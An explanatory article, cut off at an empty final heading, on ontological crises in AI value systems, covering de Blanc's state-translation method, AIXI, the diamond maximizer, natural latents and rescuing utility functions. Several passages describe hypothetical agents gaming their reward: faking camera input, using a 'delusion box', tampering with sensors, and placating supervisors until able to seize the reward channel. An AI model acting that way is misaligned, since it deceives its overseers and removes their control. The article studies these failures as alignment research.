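# Ontological crises and ontology identification: keeping an AI's goals meaningful as its model of the world changes

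## Why might an AI's goal stop making sense when its model of the world changes?

An agent faces an ontological crisis when its goal refers to things in a model of the world that it no longer believes. Peter de Blanc described the problem under this name in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), while working at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The problem matters for AI safety because designers have to state a goal early, in terms they and the machine share at the time, while a capable machine will keep learning and may come to describe the world in quite different terms.

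A world-model is whatever an agent uses to predict what will happen, including the effects of its own actions. It could be a set of equations, a simulation or a trained neural network. A model's ontology is the kinds of things and states it contains, such as pieces and squares for a chess program or atoms and bonds for a chemist. A utility function assigns a number to each possible state or history of the world, with higher numbers for those the agent prefers. To choose an action, the agent predicts the possible outcomes of each option, multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability, and picks the option with the highest total. This works only if the utility function accepts outcomes in the form the world-model produces.

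That condition is easy to meet when a programmer writes both parts. De Blanc points out that someone who assigns utilities by hand has to understand the ontology, and will usually understand one they designed. But an agent stuck with a fixed ontology is not very powerful. The more interesting case is an agent that starts with a model its programmers understand and later replaces it with a better one.

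De Blanc's example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a set temperature. In its model, temperature depends on how atoms move, so its utility function takes the movements of atoms as input and returns a number. The agent then adopts quantum physics. In the new model, atoms are not fundamental and have no sharp boundaries, and the model may not refer to atoms at all. The agent can predict the future better than before, but its model no longer supplies the input its utility function needs.

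Physicists could carry the idea of temperature over into quantum theory because they knew what they had wanted the concept for. The agent's utility function contains only the old formula, with no instruction for what to do when the formula's terms disappear. For some other goals, even a sympathetic interpreter would struggle to find a replacement. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Tegmark (2014) imagines an AI whose task is to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven, and which then learns enough about human beings to conclude that there are no souls. Tegmark also suggests that the only programmable goals certain to stay well defined as an AI grows more intelligent are those expressed purely in physical quantities, such as arrangements of particles. The temperature example counts against this, because its goal is purely physical and a change in physics still leaves it undefined.

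### Goals defined on observations

One way to avoid this problem is to define the agent's utility function on its sensor signals instead of its model of the world. The set of signals its sensors can deliver stays the same whatever the agent comes to believe about atoms, so the function always has valid input. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent with unlimited computing power, works this way.

AIXI treats every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of its environment. Each program takes the agent's actions as input and outputs the observations the agent should receive, each of which includes a numerical reward. A program *n* bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more. As observations come in, AIXI discards the programs that predicted something else. It then looks ahead a fixed number of steps, calculates the expected reward of every possible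 sequence of actions under the remaining programs, and takes the first action of the best sequence. No real computer could do this, but theorists still use AIXI as a reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-authored, places Universal AI, the theory that grew out of AIXI, at the endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence.

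AIXI, which maximises a reward signal, does not have ontological crises. But De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about changes in its environment, and the reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. An agent that maximises the proxy has a reason to tamper with whatever produces it.

*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, a MIRI technical report by Nate Soares (2015), describes an agent that receives a video stream and gets a reward above zero only when smiling human faces appear in it. A sufficiently capable agent would very likely put a photograph of many smiling faces in front of the camera and make sure it stays there. Better sensors make such a trick harder but don't remove the incentive, because the agent will still fake the scene whenever that is easier than producing the real thing. Soares also expects little from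 human supervisors who hand out the reward and penalise tampering. Once the agent has worked out that people control the reward channel, it does best to placate them until it can take the channel away.

Also in 2011, Ring and Orseau formalised the same worry in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They gave agents modelled on AIXI access to a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, that the agent expects an average of *r* without the box, and that it believes with probability *P* that the box exists. It then expects at least *P* from using the box, since a working box delivers the full reward of 1, and at most *P·r* + (1 − *P*) from leaving it alone. So the agent will use the box by the time *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), which is about 67 per cent when *r* is 0.5 and 91 per cent when *r* is 0.9. Ring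 and Orseau present their results as statements with supporting arguments, not as fully proved theorems, and they assume an agent that has explored enough to become this confident. Of the four kinds of agent they examined, only the one that seeks knowledge for its own sake avoided constant use of the box.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, point out that when people send an agent a reward to show that something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what pleased them. No observation can refute this conclusion, because the reward and the thing it was meant to signal always occur together.

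The gap also exists in ordinary machine learning. Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an article on a website that explained AI alignment to a general audience, describes a person who wants an agent to put one apricot on a plate. The agent receives only a camera image and the signal from a button that the person presses.

Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposed computing utility from the agent's model of the world, so that the agent gains nothing by fooling its camera. Hibbard acknowledged that the designers must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they can supply only specifications for the agent to match against structures in the model later. If a specification matches nothing, the agent fails or keeps searching. AIXI avoids this difficulty because its goal is defined in terms of its sensor inputs.

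### MIRI's statement of the problem

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) reach the same point in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's technical research agenda, by asking how to score an agent's success. They begin with Legg and Hutter's 2007 measure of intelligence, which adds up the rewards an agent would collect across all computable environments and gives simple environments more weight. Because the measure depends only on what the agent observes, it gives high scores to agents that seize control of their observations.

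A better measure would be based on the whole history of the environment, including what the agent didn't see. In Hutter's framework, this history consists of a program and the record of the agent's actions and observations. But people state goals in terms of things like money or flourishing human beings, so the scorer also has to evaluate the history in those terms. Soares and Fallenstein's agenda labels this step "Technical problem (Ontology Identification)". Given a goal stated in some ontology and a world-model, the problem is to determine "how can the ontology of the goals be identified in the world model?" and which types of world-model make this possible. The retitled edition, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, keeps the same wording.

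If some types of model have contents that no method of inspection can reveal, designers might do better to build agents that use another type than to look for a better method.

Soares thinks it plausible that any detailed model of a world containing diamonds has some part that roughly corresponds to atoms. An accurate quantum model would contain systems that behave like atoms, much as an atomic model contains systems that behave like water. But the correspondence may be complicated and full of edge cases, and a scoring rule has to handle all of them.

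### The diamond maximizer

To study this difficulty on its own, MIRI's researchers needed a goal that brought few others with it. They chose diamond. The diamond maximizer is a hypothetical agent whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, where a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. The utility of a whole history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend in that condition, measured as an interval in relativistic spacetime. (An early version of the page had three other carbon atoms where it should have had four. A reader caught the slip. Three is the number for graphite.)

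Maximizing diamond is a simple goal, so it helps separate two explanations of why alignment is hard, that human values are complicated and that any goal is hard to specify. Because human values are complicated, a simplified version of them may score highest in an outcome nobody wanted. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) gives the example of a machine built to maximize signs of positive human emotion, which would make vast numbers of animatronic figures that imitate happiness. Diamond has little or no hidden complexity, so if nobody can specify a diamond maximizer even with unlimited computing power, complicated values cannot be the whole explanation.

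The full problem involves more than ontology. The agent would have to recognise its own computer as a physical part of the world so as not to wreck it. It would also have to keep its goal intact while modifying itself or building other agents. It might meet others that can predict its choices, which complicates decision theory, and some mathematical questions stay unsettled even with a very large computer. Yudkowsky's "unreflective" diamond maximizer sets these matters aside. It runs on an imaginary machine of unlimited power, outside the physical universe and connected to it only through inputs and outputs, and nothing in the universe makes decisions by predicting what the agent will do. Yudkowsky considers it plausible that ontology identification is then the main difficulty left.

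In a comment on Yudkowsky's page, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called diamond a good example to have at hand but doubted that this simplified problem is much easier than the one people really care about. If Christiano is right, the example is still useful for showing where a proposal fails, but solving the problem for diamond would be about as hard as solving it for human values.

Nobody knows how to replace AIXI's reward with a count of diamonds, though AIXI seems a natural starting point for the unreflective version because it has unlimited computing power and stands outside its environment. The difficulty is that AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs, which it tests only on the sensor data they predict. If the sensor is a webcam, people know what a program's output means because it has to match the camera's signal, but they don't know what the program's internal workings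 represent. One program might track every atom in the room, while another simulates quantum fields across a whole universe and reads off what happens at the camera's location. A third might simulate a civilisation whose members work out what the camera will show next. All of these could predict the same video equally well, and nobody has a general rule that takes such a program and returns the number of diamonds in the world it describes. More computing power would not supply one, because AIXI could run every program to the end and still have no indication of which bits stand for carbon. Rewarding AIXI for pictures of diamonds instead brings back the problem that it could put a photograph in front of the camera.

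More recent theory has widened the choice of goals for AIXI without removing this obstacle. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI from rewards to a much larger class of utility functions, partly because a goal that users can specify might help with alignment. Their utility functions still assign numbers to histories of actions and sensory inputs. One could try to smuggle diamonds into such a function by way of Hibbard's formula, which computes the utility of a history *h* from the internal states of the best-supported model *q*:

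u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

Here *z* is a possible history of the model's internal states, P(z | h, q) is the probability of those states given what the agent has done and observed, and u_q(h, z) is the value that the designers place on them. An agent with unlimited computing power can calculate the probabilities. For a diamond maximizer, though, u_q(h, z) has to give the amount of diamond present when the model's internal states follow *z*, and nobody knows how to read that out of an arbitrary program. Hibbard expected the approach to work for agents designed to act in the physical world, where designers know roughly what objects to expect. That is reasonable if the learned model stores people and buildings as recognisable structures, but nothing guarantees that AIXI's programs do so.

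### Replacing a model and reading someone else's

The agent in the temperature example has the advantage of being able to compare its new model with the old one, in which its utility function works. De Blanc's proposal uses both models by translating states of the new one into states of the old. Such an agent needs a way to redefine the terms of its utility function so that they refer to the intended things in the new model, a task known as utility rebinding.

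People who want to give a goal to a system that has learned its own model must connect a concept, such as diamond, to a model that they did not write and may not be able to read. The system may never have had an earlier model in which the concept was clearly represented. A later version of this problem is eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a trained model to report what it has learned when its human judges cannot check.

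In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares imagines programmers who train a system to produce diamond. They inspect its first world-model, find where it represents atoms, and hard-code a tool that picks the atoms out. The system then develops a nuclear model in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool may now find no carbon, even though the programmers read the first model correctly. Soares therefore calls for a way to identify what the training labels refer to that keeps working as the world-model changes. He suspects this will require a better understanding of models with several levels of description, since people seldom think about the things they value in terms of atoms.

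## Can a formula carry a goal from an old model to a new one?

Under de Blanc's proposal, the agent finds the old states that each state of the new model most resembles, and gives the new state their utility. Before the agent is switched on, programmers would write a utility function for one ontology they understand, and software would translate it into every other ontology the agent might adopt. De Blanc works out the case of an old ontology, O₀, and a new one, O₁.

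### Translating states

The method applies to finite state models, which have a fixed number of hidden states. The world is in exactly one of these states at any time. At each step the agent sends out a motor symbol, such as "move left". The motor symbol and the current state determine the probability of each possible next state. The new state then produces a sensor symbol, with probabilities that depend on that state.

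A few matrices describe each model. For each motor symbol *x*, the transition matrix Tˣ has one column per current state, listing the probabilities of the possible next states. The sensor matrix A also has one column per state, listing the probabilities of the sensor symbols in that state. Both models use the same symbols because de Blanc treats sensors and motors as fixed parts of the agent's body.

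The translation is another matrix, φ (phi). It has one column for each state of O₁, and the entries in that column are probabilities over the states of O₀. If U is the old utility function, the new one is U∘φ, which means "translate, then apply U":

(U∘φ)(j) = Σᵢ φᵢⱼ · U(i)

A new state that translates half into an old state worth 1 and half into an old state worth 0 is therefore worth 0.5.

De Blanc sets three requirements for φ. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, so that renaming the states makes no difference. If the models are identical apart from the names of their states, φ should match each state with its counterpart. If they are nearly identical apart from the names, φ should be nearly a one-to-one matching. De Blanc expects this last case in practice, because two models of the same reality should both resemble it and therefore each other.

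To turn these requirements into something a computer can optimise, de Blanc adds a second matrix that translates old states into new ones. He writes it as φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse. The two matrices are good to the extent that they let each model simulate the other, which computer scientists call bisimulation. Suppose a state of the new model is translated with φ, the old model predicts the effect of action *x*, and the result is translated back with φ⁻¹. The outcome, φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, should be close to the new model's prediction, T₁ˣ. The same should hold in the other direction, and translated states should produce the right sensor symbols.

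De Blanc measures closeness with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p·log(p/q). It is zero when the distributions *p* and *q* are equal, grows as *q* gives less probability to things that *p* makes likely, and becomes infinite if *q* rules out something that *p* allows. For two matrices, one adds up the divergences of their columns. The agent looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that make this total as small as possible:

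Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The published formula has φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹ in the sensor terms, but the sizes of those matrices don't match. A₀ returns probabilities of sensor symbols, while φ⁻¹ takes probabilities of states. The version above follows de Blanc's prose description, in which A₀φ should be close to A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ should be close to A₀.

### The corridor

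De Blanc tried the formula on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and whose goal is to stand at the right end. The agent can move left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The agent then learns that the corridor has five cells. Intuitively, it should still go to the right end, though de Blanc allows that it might conceivably stop one step short, since the corridor is longer than expected.

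De Blanc's program used hill-climbing: it started from random matrices and kept adjusting them to lower the total until it could get no further. It found several stopping points, and the best of ten runs gave this φ:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
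| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends translate into the ends, and the new middle cell divides about evenly between the two old cells in the middle.

The simulation is far from perfect. In the old model, an agent that moves left from cell 2 always reaches the left end. To simulate this in the new model, φ⁻¹ translates old cell 2 into new cell 2 with probability 0.715, new cell 3 with probability 0.270 and new cell 1 with probability 0.014. After the agent moves left and its position is translated back, it is at the left end with probability only 0.729. This column adds log(1/0.729), or about 0.32 in natural logarithms, to the total.

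De Blanc says that φφ⁻¹ and φ⁻¹φ are both close to the identity matrix, so that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. Multiplying the matrices shows that this is true of the old states but not of the new middle cell. The two old middle cells return to themselves with a probability of about 0.85 or 0.86, and the old end cells with a probability of 1. (The published φφ⁻¹ has an entry of 0.137 that should be 0.001. The error makes its column add up to more than 1.) The new middle cell returns to itself with a probability of only 0.28, and otherwise nearly always turns into one of its neighbours, because four old cells can't preserve the differences between five new ones.

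The goal of standing at the right end carries over cleanly, since the old utilities (0, 0, 0, 1) become (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). If the agent had instead wanted to stand in the third cell, its new utilities would be the third row of the table, (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0), so it would walk to cell 4 and count cell 3 as about half as good. But the old third cell was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the longer corridor, cell 3 fits the first description and cell 4 fits the second, and the old utility function doesn't specify which distance mattered.

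The formula translates the right end better because the agent can see it. Only one old cell produces the "right end" signal, and the term D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) becomes infinite if φ maps the new right end to that cell with zero probability. The sensors nearly determine the answer for this goal, so the example is a weak test of whether the formula can translate a goal that the sensors don't reveal.

### Objections to the method

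De Blanc intended the method as a starting point and acknowledges its limits. It is ad hoc, covers only one class of models and takes too much computation for large ones. It does not yet handle agents that gain new sensors or motors, models whose time steps differ in length, or continuous states. De Blanc also questions the sharp line between not knowing which model is correct and not knowing which state the world is in, and suggests that one might instead use a single model, assign utilities to some of its states and have the agent generalise to the others. De Blanc also suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

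In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter thought the search for specific algorithms was doomed or "highly premature" because choosing an ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems. Another asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which gives different results depending on which distribution comes first. De Blanc fixes the order by treating each model's own predictions as the true distribution, but he gives no reason why this measure should suit goals better than another.

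Constructing φ from scratch may also be a mistake, because the evidence that persuades a scientist to adopt a new theory usually shows how it connects with the old one. Special relativity, for instance, put an upper limit on velocities and also supplied the rule for combining them. An agent that compares only the finished matrices ignores this information. The objection is weaker for a system that learned its model from raw data and never held the designers' model.

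U∘φ may also be too coarse. Suppose the old model divides a line into ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and the agent values each position at its number. A better model distinguishes a hundred positions, numbered 0 to 99, and φ maps each one to an old position by dropping the last digit. The agent now gains nothing by moving from 20 to 29, but gains a full unit by moving from 29 to 30. Utility that rises steadily seems closer to the original goal. One remedy is to choose the smoothest or simplest utility function whose average over each group of ten positions matches the old value, but designers would then also have to specify a preference among utility functions. Since φ can assign probabilities, it can also soften the steps by blending neighbouring states, as it did for the middle cell of the corridor. But the amount of blending depends on how well the models simulate each other, which may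 have little to do with what the designers wanted.

Blending makes every new utility an average of old ones, so the agent can never rate anything in the new model above the best state of the old model or below the worst. If the agent discovers a danger that the old model couldn't represent, φ still has to map that danger to states in the old model.

### A corridor with a staged copy

Deception causes a more serious failure. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a world in state X where someone has tampered with the sensors so that they show state Y. The formula gives its best score to a φ that translates X into Y, because Y reproduces exactly what the old model expects. The designers would want φ to translate X into something more like "a state in which the sensors show Y". Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that de Blanc never claimed to solve the worst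 case.

A variation on the corridor, devised for this report, shows why the failure is hard to avoid. The agent starts with the four-cell model and then learns that there are two corridors, one real and one a stage set. Each has four cells with the same sensors and movements. A third action takes the agent from any cell to the matching cell of the other corridor. In the old model, this action does nothing. The designers want the agent at the right end of the real corridor.

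The new model has eight states. Swapping the real cells with the staged cells leaves every entry in its matrices unchanged, so a φ that depends only on structure can't treat the two right ends differently. If the search settles on a φ that favours the real corridor, a mirror image that favours the stage set would have exactly the same score.

The sensor term makes things worse. If φ gives the staged right end a utility of *u*, that column adds log(1/*u*) to the total, which is about 4.6 when *u* is 0.01 and infinite when *u* is 0. The penalty disappears only when *u* is 1, which means the agent values the stage set as highly as the real corridor.

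The symmetry follows from requiring φ to depend on structure alone, so a better search or a different measure of distance would not remove it. Breaking the symmetry doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the real floor is slippery in a way the old model left out, while the stage set behaves just as the old model predicts. The stage set then matches the old model better than the real corridor does. The agent needs information about which corridor its designers meant, and the two models don't contain it.

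### When a translation is guaranteed to exist

De Blanc's procedure returns some φ however badly the two models fit together. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when a translation has to exist. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables, which are quantities that aren't directly observed. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew his could work out hers. Since she doesn't know which latent variable Bob uses, the guarantee has to hold for any that fully explains the connection between X₁ and X₂.

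Her variable must meet two conditions, mediation and redundancy. Mediation means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once one knows the variable's value, so the variable accounts for everything they have in common. Redundancy means that one can work out the value from either X₁ or X₂ alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent.

Suppose that a die, which may be loaded, is rolled 1,000 times, with X₁ being the first 500 rolls and X₂ the second 500. The latent variable is the die's bias. Once the bias is known, the first 500 rolls don't help predict the second 500, so mediation holds. Either half alone gives nearly the same estimate of the bias, so redundancy holds approximately.

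Bob might predict the same rolls with a large, tangled neural network that contains nothing labelled "die". In *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, a 2024 post, Wentworth concludes that any set of the network's activations that makes the two halves of the rolls independent must approximately encode the bias, perhaps along with other things. If someone inspecting the network can also estimate those activations from either half, they approximately encode the bias and nothing else.

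The proof first shows that Bob's variable must contain all the information the two halves share, because otherwise the halves would still be correlated after one learned its value. Either half alone is enough to work out a natural latent, so the natural latent is part of this shared information, and Bob's variable must determine it.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since knowing X₁ leaves nothing about it to explain. He can also use X₂. For Alice's variable to be a function of Bob's in both cases, X₁ and X₂ must each determine it on their own, which is the redundancy condition. Natural latents are therefore the only variables satisfying mediation that have the guarantee.

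Both results tolerate small errors in the two conditions. For example, Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and flip it in two batches of 1,000. After seeing one batch, an observer has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the other, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has on average at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority result.

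Temperature is also a natural latent of a gas at equilibrium. Every sizeable chunk of the gas indicates nearly the same temperature, and the detailed states of well-separated chunks are independent given that temperature. This helps explain why the concept could survive a change of physics.

### What the theorem leaves open for goals

Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some feature of X₁ always agrees with some feature of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are otherwise independent. A little noise is enough to break this agreement. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, a post from July 2026, works out the resulting trade-off between the two conditions for normally distributed observations and checks part of it on the die.

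Suppose a single number describes the die's bias, such as the probability of rolling a six. Mediation holds perfectly for the exact bias. But after one run of rolls, a second run of the same length always adds about half a bit of information about the bias. Longer runs don't reduce this amount, because the second run still doubles the data and so halves the variance of the estimate. A cruder variable, such as the bias rounded to the nearest tenth, is easier to recover from either run but leaves some of the agreement between the runs unexplained. For many goals a rounded concept is probably good enough, as long as the agent doesn't seek out the cases where the rounding matters.

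The assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions is harder to justify for an agent in an ontological crisis, which may have changed models because the old one predicted badly. In de Blanc's corridor, for example, the old model predicts that an agent starting at the left end will see the right end after three steps to the right, and the new model does not. The theorem still applies to any parts of the world on which two models agree, but near agreement isn't always enough.

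Wentworth and Lorell constructed a counterexample in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). Two agents, Alice and Bob, study a channel that takes in a million bits and sends out a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, yet Alice's natural latent contains the whole million-bit message and Bob's contains nothing. Some readers reasonably doubted that agents with such different beliefs nearly agree in any useful sense. Wentworth and Lorell later added a bound for latent variables built in one particular way, but called it mediocre because it weakens as the number of variables grows.

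People's goals also involve concepts such as trees and friends, which Wentworth expects to require several natural latents in combination. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation deals with many concepts at once. Abram Demski's 2025 review, *Condensation*, compares it to organising the notebooks at an information desk. A clerk must fetch every notebook relevant to any of a visitor's questions, while fetching as little text as possible, so information that several answers share gets its own notebook. Eisenstat proved that people who organise the same data nearly optimally arrive at concepts they can translate into one another. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* derives the agreement between natural latents as a special case. Both theories show that a translation exists under certain conditions, but designers must still find the relevant variables in a particular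 model.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Natural Latents* pointed out that typical sensors often can't determine, even approximately, the things people care about. In the staged corridor, no sequence of readings shows which corridor the agent is in, so a variable that records both the agent's cell and its corridor fails the redundancy condition. By the converse Wentworth and Lorell proved, another model could predict every reading equally well without containing that variable. The goal of standing in the real corridor would then refer to nothing in that model.

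## What should an AI do when the thing it values turns out to be made of parts?

Designers could try to avoid translation by building an agent that never changes its ontology. If all its hypotheses describe worlds of atoms, the term "carbon atom" will always refer to something. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes such an agent, AIXI-atomic, and explains why it would still fail to make diamonds.

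### An agent that can believe only in atoms

Imagine programmers who know atomic physics but have never heard of protons or neutrons. They modify AIXI so that its hypotheses are simulated universes of classical atoms instead of arbitrary programs. Each simulated atom has a number for its element (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms bonded to it. A carbon atom in a diamond is an atom numbered 6 whose list contains exactly four others numbered 6, and the utility function counts atoms of this kind. The programmers can write that function because they chose how the hypotheses represent atoms.

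The example makes the programmers' job easier in two ways. Classical physics implies that a hot object emits unlimited energy at short wavelengths, so they have patched its rules to fit everything they have seen so far. The agent also knows how to convert simulated light at its webcam into the data the webcam would send.

Suppose the agent then sees the results of quantum experiments, which the patched rules don't predict. It can't conclude that atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses allows that. It could explain each result by some odd arrangement of atoms, but that explanation gets longer with every experiment. A shorter explanation is that the universe of classical atoms contains an enormous computer, itself made of atoms, which simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows. The description of this computer stays the same length however many experiments it explains,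 so AIXI-atomic comes to believe the computer exists.

On this hypothesis, the diamond in a wedding ring is only data in the giant computer's memory, and the utility function gives it no value. The function counts only diamonds in the outer universe, where the fundamental carbon would be. AIXI-atomic therefore chooses its actions for their effects there, and nobody knows what those actions would be.

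A little arithmetic shows that this agent behaves just like one that believes in quarks and doesn't care about them. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.999 to a universe made of quarks and 0.001 to a universe of fundamental atoms. Plan A would make a million diamonds if the universe is made of quarks and none otherwise. Plan B would make one diamond if the universe is made of fundamental atoms and none otherwise. The expected utilities depend on how the agent treats quarks:

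| Agent | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Believes in quarks, but values only fundamental carbon | 0 | 0.001 |
| Gives quark universes zero probability | 0 | 1 |
| Believes in quarks and values carbon made of them | 999,000 | 0.001 |

For any plan, the second agent's figure is a thousand times the first agent's, so the two always make the same choices. Stronger evidence for quarks doesn't change the first agent's choice. If their probability rises to 0.999999, plan B is worth 0.000001 and plan A is still worth nothing. The choice also stays the same if the agent gives every quark universe the same nonzero value. With a value of 5 and a quark probability of 0.999, plan A would score 4.995 and plan B 4.996.

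A commenter on LessWrong objected that an agent like this never has an ontological crisis. If its beliefs and its goal share one ontology from the start, it can't abandon that ontology. It will either become increasingly confused or explain what it sees in the old terms, and its utility function will keep working in both cases. De Blanc's agent is different because it explicitly replaces one ontology with another.

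The objection is correct about AIXI-atomic, whose utility function never receives an input it can't handle. But the same commenter conceded that a utility function written by people might stop corresponding to reality in the way its writers intended, which is what happens here. This may be worse for the designers than a crisis, because a program whose utility function is undefined will probably stop with an error, while AIXI-atomic keeps planning for a universe that doesn't exist.

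Programmers could write quantum fields into the hypotheses, which would prevent this particular mistake. But physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and they may yet find something more fundamental. A working system would probably face the problem much sooner, when it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

### Rescuing the utility function

A sensible diamond maximizer that learned nuclear physics would decide that a carbon atom is a six-proton nucleus and its electrons, and that a bond is a pair of shared electrons. It would then change its utility function to count those, which is an example of utility rebinding. According to *Ontology identification problem*, nobody has proposed even a candidate formula for utility rebinding. De Blanc's map is arguably a candidate for small models, but it matches states that behave alike and doesn't represent one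 thing as being made of another.

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky proposes that if X turns out to consist of Y, one should by default value Y as one valued X. He models this norm on the old rule that a new scientific theory must "save the phenomena". Astronomers who put the Sun at the centre of the solar system still had to explain why it appears to rise every morning. In the same way, discovering what people are made of shouldn't by itself change how much anyone cares about them.

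His main example is heat. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake and wanted the world to be warm, just as they want their friends to be happy and not merely seem happy. Then scientists prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some people despair and conclude that heat doesn't exist, that there are only particles with no temperature, and that their feeling of warmth was an illusion. Others reply that the warm water does contain heat, and that physicists have discovered what heat is made of.

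Yudkowsky argues that the despairing group has confused a fact with a value judgement. Heat isn't a basic ingredient of the universe, but no experiment supports the value judgement that only basic heat could be worth having. People find that judgement tempting because their emotions respond to a built-in picture of the world in which warmth is simple, and imagining particles as tiny billiard balls doesn't trigger the same feelings. There was never any reason to expect the lowest level of physics to match the built-in picture. Since people can't rewrite their emotions, he suggests that they make a habit of imagining warmth whenever they imagine fast-moving particles.

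The people who despair have the same kind of utility function as AIXI-atomic, which places no value on carbon unless it is fundamental.

Heat is a favourable example because one can easily picture fast particles knocking into slow ones and speeding them up, or shaking an ice cube apart. The connection between neurons and happiness is much harder to picture, and a rule linking the two can feel arbitrary. Yudkowsky holds that the norm applies there too, since difficulty imagining a connection is not evidence against it. For such cases, he suggests asking what one would think if one had grown up knowing the truth and had never heard that it was upsetting.

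### Why consistency doesn't settle the matter

Yudkowsky compares three agents. The first knows it is confused about heat and wants to resolve the confusion. The second has erased all its feelings about warmth and doesn't want them back. The third values disordered molecular motion the way people used to value warmth. The second and third are both consistent, and neither wants to become the other. Yudkowsky admits that the first agent therefore can't choose between them by asking which one is consistent.

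This means the norm could be called circular, because it seems to persuade only those who already accept it. Yudkowsky replies that he is addressing the confused agent, which hasn't yet adopted any principles and still has its feelings about warmth. To that agent, giving up everything it cares about should look like a poor way to clear up a confusion.

The same charge applies to the norm itself, because it relies on "should", which is one of the concepts that may need rescuing. Many people feel that rightness is a basic property of the world, and that anyone who fully understood it would have to act on it. If no such property exists, it is unclear what it could mean to say how they should respond. Yudkowsky grants that one could call his argument circular, but says one could equally call it self-consistent. People begin with a rough idea of "better", use it to decide that keeping the idea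 is better than dropping it, and find that keeping it is also better by the clearer version they end up with.

This reply shows that the norm doesn't undermine itself. But the agent that has erased its feelings about warmth is self-consistent too, so the case for the norm has to rest on the confused agent's intuition. That may be enough for people, who nearly all have such intuitions and can't delete them. A machine may have only its utility function. AIXI-atomic isn't confused, has no leftover feelings about diamonds, and would gain nothing by its own standards from changing its goal. Designers who want an agent to rescue its utility function would have to build in that disposition beforehand.

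### When one valued thing turns out to be two

People call both chilli peppers and fireplaces hot. If they had valued the two as a single kind of warmth, they would learn from science that they had been valuing two different things. Yudkowsky says that both would keep their value by default, though people might reasonably decide that they no longer felt the same about each. If they kept valuing both, they would also have to decide how much of one is worth how much of the other, which they didn't have to do when they thought the two were the same.

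LessWrong users have discussed a more troublesome case, in which an agent that tries to maximise pleasure over time learns about relativity. Someone travelling at 80 per cent of the speed of light ages six years for every ten that pass on Earth, so an 80-year life lasts about 133 Earth years. An agent that counts Earth years has a reason to launch happy people into space at high speed. If it counts the years people experience, and has only a century of Earth time to work with, it does better to keep everyone still. The original goal doesn't favour either count, because the two agreed in the old physics.

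*Ontological Crises* (2018), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, notes that writers on AI usually choose examples where people find the right resolution fairly obvious. Heat is one such example, and it makes the norm look more decisive than it is.

### Values built on a mistaken theory

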